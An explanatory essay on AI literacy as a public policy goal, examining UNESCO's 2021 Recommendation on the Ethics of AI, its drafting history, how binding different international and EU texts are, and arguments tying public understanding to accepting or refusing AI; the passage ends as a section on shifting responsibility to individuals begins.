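# Public AI literacy as a policy goal: what UNESCO and others ask of states, and what has come of it

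## What AI literacy means and how international texts bind states

AI literacy is the knowledge, skills and attitudes that a non-specialist needs to understand, judge, use or decline artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The phrase comes from education research and moved into public policy within a few years. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (the Recommendation). Among other things, it asks governments to teach the public about AI. Since then the European Union has written AI literacy into law, and countries as different as Estonia, China and the United Arab Emirates have brought AI into their schools. These governments do not all mean the same thing by AI literacy, and the texts behind their programmes differ greatly in what they require.

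### How AI systems learn, and where people meet them

Most present AI systems get their behaviour from examples, whereas a conventional computer program follows instructions written by a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual method, deep learning. Developers pass text, images or sound through a network of simple calculating units. When the network's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strength of the connections between units (the "weights") to bring the next output a little closer to the target. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold many patterns, such as edges and faces in pictures or which words tend to follow which. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding the answers people prefer, and add a chat window, filters and web search to make a product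 the public can use.

This way of building software makes mistakes hard to trace. An engineer who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer finds a vast quantity of numbers instead of a readable rule, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, adds that this opacity, which even experts cannot see through, can lead people to trust a system more than they should. Chatbots still sometimes make false statements, in the same fluent prose as true ones. They also tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, and someone who only asks in one language is unlikely to notice.

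Bias is even harder for most people to spot. Suppose a firm trains a model on its last ten years of hiring decisions, and its managers often turned down good applicants from one part of town. The model will probably learn to score those applicants lower, though nobody programmed it to. Removing addresses from the data may not help if the name of a school gives the same information. A rejected applicant can't detect this pattern from a single rejection, because seeing it requires comparing thousands of them.

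That applicant also never chose to deal with an AI system, which is common. People choose to open a chatbot, but they do not choose the systems that rank their search results, score their job applications or flag their exam answers as suspicious. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, reported that users of common platforms often do not realise that AI is at work. Where AI helps to decide who gets a job, or estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend, they found that those affected often cannot report an error, learn the reasons or hold anyone responsible. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge such decisions, but Long and Magerko judged that right difficult to use in practice.

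Schools have systems of this kind too. *Governing AI in Education*, a comparison of international rules by Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, lists admissions, automated grading and exam monitoring among the uses that EU law classes as high-risk. A pupil wrongly flagged for cheating by monitoring software needs to know that software made the judgement, that such software makes mistakes, and whom she can appeal to, none of which she would learn from a lesson in writing good chatbot prompts.

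### Four uses of one phrase

Most research still starts from the definition Long and Magerko gave in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They called AI literacy a set of competencies that lets people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it effectively, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They drew 17 such competencies from a review of 150 documents, including textbooks, course syllabuses and opinion polls. Some are technical, such as knowing that computers often learn from data, including one's own. Others concern judgement, such as telling which problems suit AI and which are better left to people, or describing the main ethical disputes. Long and Magerko did not require programming because they thought it would keep out many of the people who most need the other competencies.

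The definition is broad, and researchers apply the term even more broadly. *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (Gu and Ericson, 2025) reviewed 124 studies, nearly all published between 2020 and July 2024, and found the term used both for kindergarten children playing with social robots and for undergraduates practising with ChatGPT. For public policy, it helps to separate four uses of the phrase.

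In its simplest sense, AI literacy means *using tools*, such as getting good work out of a chatbot or an image generator. Research on this use grew so fast from 2023 that by mid-2024 it far exceeded the rest of the field in Gu and Ericson's count. A second meaning is *knowing how AI works*. In one project they describe, 29 pupils in grades 7 to 10 trained image-recognition networks and used them to steer robot cars. A third is *judging the effects of AI*, which means asking whom a system helps or harms and whether it should be used at all, as when pupils examine an automated decision and work out who is answerable for it. The last is *taking part in decisions about AI*, which means having a say, as a citizen, in which systems a school, an employer or a government may adopt and under what rules.

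The four overlap in practice. Thirty-four of the 124 studies taught the technical side first and then used it to explain social effects. That order seems sensible, since the hiring example above is hard to follow for someone who does not know that models learn from past data. But learning one does not mean learning the others. Gu and Ericson found relatively few studies that taught people both to use AI tools and to be critical of them. *Thematic Working Group 5* (2026), a text on AI literacy in teaching, similarly distinguishes learning *about* AI from learning *with* it. A class can use an adaptive maths tutor all year and learn maths but nothing about AI, so a government cannot measure AI literacy by counting software licences.

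Writers disagree about how much of this list counts as literacy. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) limits literacy to a basic grasp of how AI works and affects society, and classes critical evaluation and governance as "advanced competencies" that build on it. This fits poorly with Long and Magerko's definition, which puts critical evaluation first. A ministry that accepts the narrower view can also call its task finished before anyone has learned to question an AI system.

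Lund and Teel (2026) argue in *AI Literacy* that present frameworks train people to be careful consumers of AI, who check its answers and use it responsibly, when literacy should also include the ability to challenge AI systems and share in governing them. They examined four frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich democracies). They found no substantive treatment of taking part in governance in any of them. This finding depends on what counts as substantive, since by their own account Penn State's framework deals explicitly with democracy and the Commission and OECD want learners to be "ethical stewards" of AI. Their explanation for the gap is weaker. They attribute it to the interests of the institutions that write AI curricula,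 which they say are typically the ones that build AI systems, but none of the bodies behind their four examples is an AI company.

The fourth use does seem to be the neglected one, though, even outside official frameworks. None of Long and Magerko's 17 competencies is about taking part in a decision. The nearest is imagining future uses of AI and their effects, which they recommend partly because it helps with long-term policy choices. With so little agreement on the goal, the field also has no standard measure of AI literacy, as *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* acknowledges.

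### What AI literacy takes from older school aims

AI literacy builds on media and information literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information and media. Schools taught this long before chatbots, and it went through a similar argument about its scope. Lund and Teel recall that the media scholar Len Masterman wanted pupils to examine the institutions and economic interests behind media texts, as well as read and produce them. Information literacy, which began among librarians, likewise moved from checking single sources towards asking how search systems determine what people find.

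Much of media and information literacy also applies to AI. It is useful to ask who made a chatbot's answer, from what, and for what purpose. These questions are harder to settle than with a newspaper article, which has an author and reads the same for everyone. A chatbot generates a new answer for each user and may not name a source that the reader could check. Media and information literacy is less useful for systems that score people, because an applicant whom a model has ranked 300th has received no message to analyse.

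Data literacy covers more of that ground. It means understanding how data are collected, what they can show, and what they are worth to those who hold them. Long and Magerko's 17 competencies include basic data literacy, recognising that computers learn from data, and knowing that data need interpretation because the choice of examples shapes the result. Someone with this background can see why past hiring decisions are poor examples for a computer to learn from, and why a company might offer a free service in return for a record of what its users click on. Long and Magerko also treated digital literacy, the ability to use a computer, as a precondition for all the rest, which matters in places where many adults lack it.

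### What a state owes under each kind of text

Four kinds of legal text carry AI literacy policy, and they differ in who has to act and in what follows if nobody does.

A *recommendation*, such as the Recommendation of 2021, is a text that states adopt in an international body and that asks for action without legally binding them. UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) lets the General Conference, where every member state has one vote, adopt a recommendation by a simple majority, but requires two thirds for a convention (a treaty). Each state must then submit the text to its competent authorities, those with the power to act on it, within a year of the end of the session, and must report to UNESCO on what it has done. These steps are legally required, but the authorities are free to take no action on the recommendation.

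A state that ignores a UNESCO recommendation risks embarrassment at most. A member that owes more than its dues for the current and previous year normally loses its vote in the General Conference, but the constitution sets no such penalty for ignoring a recommendation. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to carry out UNESCO's education recommendations, and a UNESCO committee follows up on them and examines complaints. When the Recommendation passed, UNESCO's then head, Audrey Azoulay, described it as a global framework that gives member states the responsibility to apply it (Computer Weekly, *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*). The OECD (2026), in its catalogue of AI policies, refers to "voluntary implementation". UNESCO has little room to go further in schools, because its constitution forbids it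 to intervene in matters essentially within a state's own jurisdiction, partly to protect the independence of national education systems.

A *treaty* binds the states that ratify it, once enough of them have done so. Governments negotiate and sign the text, but a signature mostly announces an intention. The full obligations begin with ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. One example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed that the convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories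 and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so no member state had yet ratified the convention, and it was not in force two years after it opened for signature.

Even if the treaty came into force, it would leave governments much discretion in how to apply it. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies. The EU said it would do so through its own AI law, and Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures". A party that did nothing would breach international law and have to explain itself to the other parties, but the treaty gives no court the power to fine it.

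An *EU regulation* is much stronger. The European Commission proposes it, the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it, and it then applies directly in every member state without any national law. The AI Act of 2024 is such a regulation. As adopted, its Article 4 obliges providers (those who develop an AI system or put it on the market) and deployers (those who use one in their work) to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who run systems on their behalf. Chumachenko and colleagues date the duty from 2 February 2025. The duty falls directly on companies and public bodies, so a government cannot cancel it by inaction. If a state fails in its own part, such as setting up a supervisory authority, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine a state that ignores its judgment.

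Article 4 is binding but narrow in scope. A school that uses AI to grade essays is a deployer and has to train the teachers who operate the system, but Article 4 gives their pupils no right to be taught about AI. The EU could not easily add such a right, because its founding treaties leave the content of teaching to the member states.

The last of the four, the *national curriculum order*, is the only one that puts lessons on a timetable. A cabinet, an education ministry or, in many federal countries, a state or province issues it, and it binds schools. In May 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates made AI a subject in government schools from kindergarten to grade 12, starting that autumn. A school that ignores such an order answers to the authority that inspects it and usually pays its staff. A state that never issues one breaks no international rule, and its schools can choose whether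 to teach about AI.

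## UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation: what it asks of states in public education

In November 2021, UNESCO's members agreed on what the public should learn about AI, though the agreement does not oblige any state to change its curriculum. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has 141 numbered paragraphs, on subjects from museum collections to brain-computer interfaces, and nine of them hold most of its content on public education. Paragraphs 44 and 45 set out "awareness and literacy" as one of ten principles. The other seven, in later chapters on education and on communication, describe what states should do to put that principle into practice.

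### Paragraph 44, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 44 of the Recommendation calls for public understanding of AI technologies and of "the value of data", but the drafters did not explain what they meant by that value. A hospital's scans, for example, are very valuable to a firm that trains diagnostic models, and may one day help the patients they came from. The Recommendation supports both protecting and sharing data. It asks states to keep individuals in control of their personal data (paragraph 73) and to encourage companies to share the data they collect for research and public benefit (paragraph 77). A ministry could therefore teach "the value of data" as a reason to guard data or as a reason to share it, and follow paragraph 44 either way.

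The means include open and accessible education, civic engagement, training in digital skills and AI ethics, and media and information literacy. A programme confined to schools would fall well short of what the Recommendation asks, because the sentence refers to "all members of society", most of whom are no longer in school.

The Recommendation says seven groups should jointly lead the work of promoting public understanding of AI: governments, intergovernmental organisations, civil society, academia, the media, community leaders and the private sector. Because the sentence is in the passive (understanding "should be promoted"), it does not require any one of them to start the work, or to step in if the others do nothing.

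The private sector's place on this list is awkward. The Recommendation lets a company that sells a chatbot help lead the lessons in which people decide whether to use it, yet the same sentence calls for protecting those people from "undue influence". Involving companies makes sense because they know their own systems best, and many education ministries lack the staff to write an AI course alone. But the Recommendation has no rule on conflicts of interest in teaching, so a state can follow it fully without deciding who checks company-made materials or whether a company may teach with its own product.

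Paragraph 44 includes public participation in decisions about AI, which Lund and Teel looked for in four official frameworks and did not find. But it presents participation as a step towards better personal choices, so that people can "take informed decisions about their use of AI systems". One might expect the reverse, with people becoming informed so that they can take part in public decisions.

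The words "their use" also leave out a job applicant ranked by an AI model, because the employer is the one using it. Paragraph 38, on transparency, helps her more, because under it people should know when a decision about them rests on AI, and should be able to learn the reasons and ask a member of staff to review it. Paragraph 44 does not mention the option of rejecting AI technologies altogether, though other passages do. The Recommendation does not define "undue influence". The closest it comes is a warning in paragraph 125 about AI that manipulates people's cognitive biases.

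Paragraph 45 adds that lessons on the effects of AI should include learning "about, through and for human rights", a formula that follows the UN's 2011 Declaration on Human Rights Education and Training. Learning *about* rights means knowing what they are, learning *through* them means being taught in a way that respects the rights of pupils and teachers, and learning *for* them means becoming able to use one's own rights and defend other people's. In a class on exam-monitoring software, for example, pupils would learn what the right to privacy covers and how to contest a false accusation, and the school would not test the software on them without their agreement. This is probably the most demanding idea in the Recommendation's education passages, because a school could teach every fact correctly and still fail through its own conduct. It is also easy to overlook, since the formula does not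 reappear in any of the paragraphs addressed to states.

### Seven demands on states

All seven of those paragraphs open with "Member States should", but the verbs that follow differ, and some are easier to check than others. An outsider can check whether a state has *developed* a curriculum, but a government can *promote* almost anything by doing very little, such as putting up a poster.

| Paragraph | Subject | What states "should" do | Target, budget, deadline or measure |
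|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | AI literacy for the public | "work with" others "to provide" it | None; the education should be "adequate" |
| 102 | Prerequisite skills | "promote" them | None |
| 103 | Awareness programmes | "promote" them | None |
| 104 | AI used in teaching | "encourage" research; "ensure" that AI empowers pupils and teachers | An "adequate assessment" of the effects on education, with no method or date |
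| 105 | Inclusion | "promote" participation and leadership | Monitoring and sharing of good practice, with no numbers |
| 106 | AI ethics curricula | "develop" them | None |
| 114 | Media and information literacy | "invest in and promote" it | Investment, with no amount |

Under paragraph 101, the central demand, states should work with international organisations, educational institutions, companies and non-governmental bodies to give the public AI literacy education "on all levels in all countries", in order to empower people and narrow digital divides. The Recommendation does not define AI literacy or set a standard for adequate teaching, so a two-hour online course and a compulsory school subject could both qualify.

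The "prerequisite skills" in paragraph 102 include basic literacy, numeracy, coding and digital skills, media and information literacy, critical thinking and teamwork. Long and Magerko had left programming out of their definition. The list is so long that a rich country can count most of its existing curriculum as progress. The paragraph is more useful to a poor country, because it gives special weight to places with notable gaps in these skills. If a country's ten-year-olds cannot read, its government can cite the Recommendation as a reason to fund reading before AI.

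Under paragraph 103, awareness programmes should cover data, the opportunities and difficulties AI brings, and AI's effects on human rights, including children's rights, in terms that people without technical training can follow. The paragraph is the closest the Recommendation comes to a syllabus for adults, but it does not specify how many adults a programme should reach.

Paragraph 104 is more about learning *with* AI than learning *about* it, and it has the most concrete protections. States should apply "strict requirements" to systems that monitor pupils, assess their abilities or predict their behaviour. AI should support learning "without reducing cognitive abilities" and without extracting sensitive information. The paragraph also contains the only "must" in the seven paragraphs, which is that nobody may misuse the data learners generate, for commercial or other purposes. The provision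 on cognitive abilities is the hardest to apply. To find out whether a homework chatbot was weakening pupils' reasoning, a ministry would need a trial with a comparison group, which the Recommendation does not suggest.

The Recommendation largely leaves out teachers. Paragraph 104 covers research on AI in teacher training, but no paragraph calls on states to train teachers to teach about AI, although paragraph 96 provides for "AI education and digital training" for artists. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the official account of the negotiations, records that a body representing university professors and lecturers wanted states to support teachers directly as well as encourage research. The body attended only as an observer, and the adopted paragraph does not include that support.

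Under paragraph 105, states should promote the leadership, as well as the participation, of women and girls, ethnic and other minorities, people with disabilities and marginalised people in AI education. States don't have to count how many people from these groups take part, though, and without a count a ministry can't tell whether its programme reaches anyone new.

Paragraph 106, under which states should develop AI ethics curricula for all levels of education, is the firmest of the seven because it is possible to check whether a curriculum exists. The Recommendation softens the demand by adding that states should follow their national education programmes and traditions, which fits UNESCO's duty to stay out of matters within a state's own jurisdiction. It also calls for technical and ethical teaching to go together, and for online courses in local and indigenous languages and in formats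 that people with disabilities can use. Because the curricula are in AI ethics, however, a state could follow paragraph 106 with a course that doesn't teach how a model learns from data.

Paragraph 114 presents media and information literacy as a way to counter disinformation and hate speech. Under the same paragraph, people should also come to understand the benefits and possible harms of recommender systems, the software that selects which videos, posts or products a person sees next. These systems are a good example to single out because almost everyone with a smartphone uses them.

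Paragraph 114 is also the only one of the seven that calls on states to invest. The Recommendation has more specific funding provisions for other purposes, but none for AI literacy education itself. Under paragraph 88, states should have "dedicated funds from their public budgets" for schemes that support women and girls, and under paragraph 118 they should ensure "sufficient public funding" for programmes such as retraining workers whose jobs are at risk. Paragraph 64 recommends additional funding for research into literacy.

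### From the first study to the final text

The Recommendation grew out of a study by the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology, a panel of independent experts that advises UNESCO. The 2019 study already included awareness and literacy among its proposed principles. UNESCO's Executive Board welcomed it, according to UNESCO's *Estudio preliminar sobre un posible instrumento normativo* (2019), and in November 2019 the General Conference gave the Director-General two years to prepare a recommendation. In March 2020 she appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to draft it. They met online because of the pandemic and finished a first draft by mid-May.

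That version, UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), gives AI literacy less weight. The principle calls for education, public campaigns and training so that "citizens" can take informed decisions. The experts had not yet named anyone to lead the work or mentioned undue influence. They did include a sentence saying that children should be protected from foreseeable harm, have access to AI systems through education, and not lose power through their dealings with them. The demand for AI literacy education appears among measures on the economy, directly after one on monopolies, and applies especially to low- and middle-income countries. At this stage the experts seem to have seen AI literacy mainly as a way to close the gap between rich and poor countries. They wanted states only to "encourage" schools and universities to include AI ethics in their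 curricula.

UNESCO then consulted the public from June to August 2020. The cover page of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, reports more than 800 responses to an online survey, about 1,000 participants in regional meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments on the text.

This round of revision changed the literacy passages more than any other round did. The experts replaced "citizens" with "all members of society", which includes migrants and others without citizenship. They dropped public campaigns, added civic engagement, media and information literacy, and protection from undue influence, and named the seven groups that should lead the work, including the private sector. They also removed the sentence on children from the principle and wrote paragraph 45. They moved AI literacy education to a new chapter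 on education and research and extended it to all countries, with the aim of empowering people as well as narrowing divides. For AI ethics curricula, they changed "encourage" to "develop".

Governments had the text for the next nine months. Forty-eight states and two observers sent written comments by the end of 2020, and UNESCO's staff worked these into the draft in January and February. A revised version went to all members in March, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021). Around 300 people from 102 member states and a number of observers took part in the negotiations. The observers included the United States, which was not a member at the time. The first session, in April, covered only a small part of the text. Delegates then went through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in extra online consultations, which took more than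 40 hours over 12 days. They finished at a second session on 25 June.

The General Conference adopted paragraph 44 in November 2021 exactly as 24 experts had written it in September 2020 after hearing from the public. Governments may have fully agreed with it, or they may not have expected it to burden them. The second explanation seems at least as likely, since delegates argued at length over passages that might have constrained them, such as those on evaluation and on the precedence of human rights.

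They did change the demands on states. The text that delegates approved in June, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has the education paragraphs almost exactly as the General Conference adopted them, and they are longer and in places stricter than in September 2020. (Some of these changes may date from the winter, when UNESCO's staff worked in the written comments, and others from the talks themselves.)

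Paragraph 101 now included "educational institutions" among the partners who should teach the public about AI, a list that had previously included private companies but no schools or universities. Data, human rights and children's rights became subjects for awareness programmes, which brought children back into the literacy passages. All the limits on AI in teaching also date from this period: the strict requirements for monitoring pupils, the warning about cognitive abilities and the ban on misusing learners' data. The whole chapter on communication and information, with its demand for media and information literacy, was added then too. The preamble now mentions a "digital and civic literacy deficit" that keeps the public out of discussions about AI, which is a more political diagnosis than anything in the 2020 drafts.

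One change weakened the text. UNESCO's September draft said people "have the right to be aware" when a decision about them rests on an algorithm. Some delegations objected to calling this a right because they preferred to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the compromise, privacy stayed a right, but the text says only that people "should" be informed about algorithmic processing. This is a loss for AI literacy, because people who have learned to question automated decisions can't use that skill if nobody has to tell them that a decision was automated.

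Delegates also debated whether AI ethics courses should exist in local, indigenous or minority languages. They settled on "local languages, including indigenous languages", on the understanding that "local" covers minority languages too. Russia recorded its concern that omitting "minority" could cut some people off from AI ethics education. The concern has some basis, because a language that migrants brought with them is not indigenous, and a ministry could easily decide that it is not local either. Its speakers may also be among those who most need the course, because chatbots often work less well for them.

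### What "voluntary" changed

The 2020 drafts recommended that states apply the provisions. In June 2021 Russia proposed adding "on a voluntary basis". According to UNESCO's rapporteur, several delegations thought this was obvious but agreed to include it. The phrase made little legal difference, since UNESCO recommendations do not bind states.

The phrase affected the rest of the bargaining. When delegates turned to the duties of companies, they agreed not to weaken the language too much, partly because they had just made the whole text voluntary. Earlier, a large majority had refused a request from Russia and Iran to tie the paragraph on open data to domestic legislation, again partly because the Recommendation would not bind anyone. The same reasoning probably helped the education paragraphs. Governments could accept that they "should" develop curricula for all levels of education because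 nobody could force them to.

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on technology policy, wrote in August 2021 that many states had stressed in the talks that the Recommendation was entirely voluntary. GPD still expected it to carry weight, as the first authoritative text specifically on AI that governments had negotiated globally. It thought the text might influence national policy and the European rules then being prepared.

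GPD's earlier commentary, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), criticised the draft for listing around 100 detailed policy recommendations in no order of priority, so that important ones were lost among minor ones. This criticism also applies to the final text. A ministry that has the capacity to act on only five recommendations will find no guidance on whether AI literacy should be among them. GPD's examples of important recommendations included impact assessments, human oversight and transparency, but not public education.

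Later accounts sometimes make the text sound stronger than it is. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says the Recommendation "commits all 194 Member States" to its principles.

### Reporting on progress

States were also wary of outside evaluation. The drafters had provided for two UNESCO tools, a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for AI systems. Russia wanted both to be available only "upon request", arguing that evaluation was not UNESCO's job and that such a long section on it was premature. Many delegations disagreed, pointing out that the text already offered the tools only to "interested Member States", a phrase that does not appear in the September 2020 draft. A government can therefore decline the assessment and still be in line with the Recommendation.

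This leaves the reports that states write about themselves. The Recommendation sets no timetable for them, but *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), UNESCO's background paper for the 24 experts, describes a system in which UNESCO invites states to report "generally every four years". UNESCO hoped these reports would reveal good practice, gaps and new risks. Computer Weekly reported that when the Recommendation passed, Azoulay told the press UNESCO would ask its members to report regularly on their progress.

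Four years from November 2021 would put the first round of reports at about the end of 2025. Figures on how many states have reported, and on what they reported about public education, are hard to find. Even a complete set would be difficult to compare, because a state that ran one poster campaign and a state that put AI into every school could both truthfully report that they had promoted public awareness. Under paragraph 131 states should monitor their own AI ethics policies "credibly and transparently", and under paragraph 134 they "may wish to consider" setting up a commission or an observatory to help. Paragraph 133 calls for indicators and targets but does not assign anyone to write them, and the Recommendation includes none for AI literacy.

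## Why understanding is thought necessary for accepting or refusing AI

The case for teaching the public about AI starts from a simple idea, that people cannot properly accept or refuse something they do not understand. Parts of this argument appear in several passages of the Recommendation, but the drafters never joined them up. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Companies, employers and governments ask people to use AI systems, or use AI systems to make decisions about them.
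2. A person's choice to accept or refuse such a system is really her own only if she grasps what is at stake.
3. Most people do not grasp it.
4. So the state must teach them.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. Policymakers usually assume the second without defending it. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an issue of The UNESCO Courier, the editor Agnès Bardon asks, without answering, how individual autonomy, free will and freedom could survive if people lost the ability to understand and organise information. For the third step, the Recommendation cites the "literacy deficit" in its preamble but gives no figures.

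The fourth step does not follow from the other three. If people face choices they don't understand, a state could also make companies explain their products better, or ban the worst systems so that they face fewer such choices. Teaching is the right answer only if it works and adds something these measures would not.

### What UNESCO's members agreed about refusing

In paragraph 1 of the Recommendation, UNESCO's members say that AI ethics can guide societies and offer them "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies". That basis is ethical reflection on dignity, well-being and the prevention of harm, and it is for whole societies. A parliament could reject AI in weapons on these grounds without knowing how a neural network learns.

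Two other passages protect an individual's choice not to use AI. The preamble calls for "respecting the desire of some people not to take part in all technological developments", and paragraph 20 lists "the optional use of AI systems" among the personal choices that nobody should restrict. Neither passage requires people to understand AI before they opt out. Only paragraph 44 connects understanding with choice, in its phrase about informed decisions. The Council of Europe, and later the OECD and the European Commission, also treat declining to use AI as a choice that education should prepare people for.

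Policymakers therefore largely infer the link between literacy and refusal. They do so in at least three ways, which call for different kinds of knowledge.

### Consent, democratic control and self-protection

The version closest to daily life is about *individual consent*. A person decides whether to use a chatbot or let a clinic run her scan through a diagnostic model, and she can refuse even if all her neighbours accept. To decide, she needs to know about that one system, including what happens to her data, how often the system is wrong and what she loses by saying no.

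Under *democratic control*, voters, their representatives and people who answer public consultations decide together on questions such as whether the police may use face recognition. The literacy deficit in the preamble is a problem of democratic control. Citizens don't need the details of a particular product, but they do need to know what errors such systems make, who is harmed by them and what rules are possible. Not every voter needs this knowledge, since a few well-informed journalists, unions and members of parliament can ask questions for everyone else. The decision binds everyone, however, so if a city approves face recognition, a resident who understands it and objects will still have to walk past the cameras.

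Technical skill is not the main requirement for accepting or refusing AI. Lund and Teel distinguish "consumers" of AI from "agents", and class even a highly skilled user as a consumer if she only uses AI to work faster. Someone with modest skills is closer to being an agent if she asks why a system frames a question in a certain way and whose knowledge it leaves out.

The third version concerns *self-protection*, which paragraph 44 calls protection from "undue influence". It applies even to people who have not chosen to use AI. For example, a man who gets a phone call from a scammer using a clone of his grandson's voice may avoid losing his savings if he knows that voices can be cloned.

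Knowledge is a less reliable defence against subtler influence. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* points out that chatbots' confident, persuasive tone often exploits users' cognitive biases, and concludes that individual willpower is not enough to change behaviour. A company that wants to keep people watching videos can also test thousands of small changes on millions of users, and each user has at best a few school lessons to help them resist.

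A course that helps with one of the three may do little for the others. Teaching people to read privacy settings supports individual consent, but it won't help them judge a police force's plan to buy face recognition.

### The comparison with medical consent

The individual version of the argument borrows heavily from medicine, where doctors need a patient's informed consent before operating. The Recommendation also uses this concept in paragraph 33, which names informed consent as one valid legal basis for processing personal data.

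The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp gave the standard account of informed consent in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), which distinguishes two senses of the term. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a procedure, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling her decision. The second is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court, such as a signature on the right form. A patient who signs a form she has not read can meet the rules without autonomously authorising anything. Most people who click "I agree" under an AI company's terms do much the same, and AI literacy policy can be seen as an attempt to turn these clicks into autonomous authorisations.

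Requiring only "substantial" understanding also answers a common objection, that ordinary people will never understand systems that puzzle even their makers. Patients can consent to a drug without understanding pharmacology, as long as they know the facts that matter to their decision, such as its likely benefits, its side effects and the alternatives.

The comparison with medical consent only partly supports general AI education. A patient doesn't need to have studied biology to consent to an operation, but her doctor has to explain it to her first. The equivalent for AI would be a duty on the provider or deployer to explain the particular system. Most of the facts that matter, such as the system's error rate or what it does with a person's data, differ between products, so schools couldn't teach them in advance. General AI education, like health education, helps people follow the explanation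 and ask better questions, but it can't replace the explanation.

The case for educating the public is in one respect stronger for AI than for medicine. A doctor has a professional duty to act in the patient's interest, while a company that explains its own chatbot also wants to sell it. Its customers therefore need to learn from someone else more than patients do.

Some philosophers doubt that informed consent can justify so much, even in medicine. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argued that it offers only limited ethical justification, and perhaps even less when new information technologies store and handle personal data. Much of the difficulty is that people consent to something as it was described to them, not to everything that follows from it. Suppose a woman lets a clinic keep her genetic data for heart research. The data may also reveal her brother's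 risk of disease, which she never considered and he never agreed to. AI makes this worse, because a company may train a model on today's data and find a use for it in five years that nobody can describe now. The woman could not consent to that use today, however much she was taught about AI.

O'Neill's remedy was to ask less of consent. In reply, Wilson's *Is respect for autonomy defensible?* (2007) accepted that medical ethicists had misunderstood consent and autonomy, but found O'Neill's more modest view of consent's purpose inadequate. The dispute affects how much people must learn about AI. If consent mainly protects people from deception and force, as O'Neill thought, they need to know only enough to notice when someone is misleading or pressuring them. That is a much more realistic aim for a public course than understanding every system they meet, and it brings the individual version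 close to self-protection.

### Refusing without understanding, and understanding without being able to refuse

Medicine also requires understanding much more for valid consent than for valid refusal. A surgeon does wrong by operating on a patient who did not know what she was agreeing to. But if a competent adult refuses the operation, the surgeon generally has to stop, even if the patient gives poor reasons or none.

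The second step of the argument treats accepting and refusing AI alike. A refusal is probably a better decision when the person understands what the system does. But a government that respected only informed refusals could dismiss anyone who objected to its systems as ignorant and respond only by offering them training. The preamble's statement of respect for people who simply do not wish to take part is a safeguard against this. The argument does not depend on whether people who learn more about AI become more likely to accept it or to refuse it, which is a question for experiments.

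The opposite case, in which people understand a system but cannot refuse it, is probably more common. A job applicant may understand hiring software well, but if every large employer in her field uses it, she must accept being scored or look for another career. Paragraph 20 protects optional use but does not make anyone responsible for keeping a human alternative available. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, her consent means little unless she understands the decision and is free from other people's control over it, and education can provide only the understanding. Her knowledge may still help her spot an error and ask for the review that paragraph 38 recommends.

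People also make sensible choices about things they do not understand. Most airline passengers could not explain why a wing produces lift, but they fly because they trust engineers, inspectors and accident investigators to have done their work. Paragraph 12 of the Recommendation takes the same approach to AI. It states that people should have "good reason to trust" AI systems and that thorough monitoring is essential to this. If regulators are competent and independent, a few hundred specialists could instead hold much of the knowledge that step 2 requires of each citizen.

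Most countries do not have such regulators for AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 countries and jurisdictions, using evidence up to September 2025, and found that only 28 had independent oversight bodies. It also found credible evidence that 35 governments were themselves using AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk to rights or democracy. Where a government misuses AI, trusting its regulators would be a mistake, and people have more reason to learn about AI themselves. Even in well-run countries, citizens need some knowledge to judge whether a regulator deserves their trust, though more about institutions than about algorithms.

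### Does literacy shift responsibility to individuals?

Critics of AI literacy policy object mainly to the fourth step. They argue that if the remedy for a harmful system is a better-informed public, the people it harms have a duty to learn, while its makers and the governments that allow it can carry on as before.

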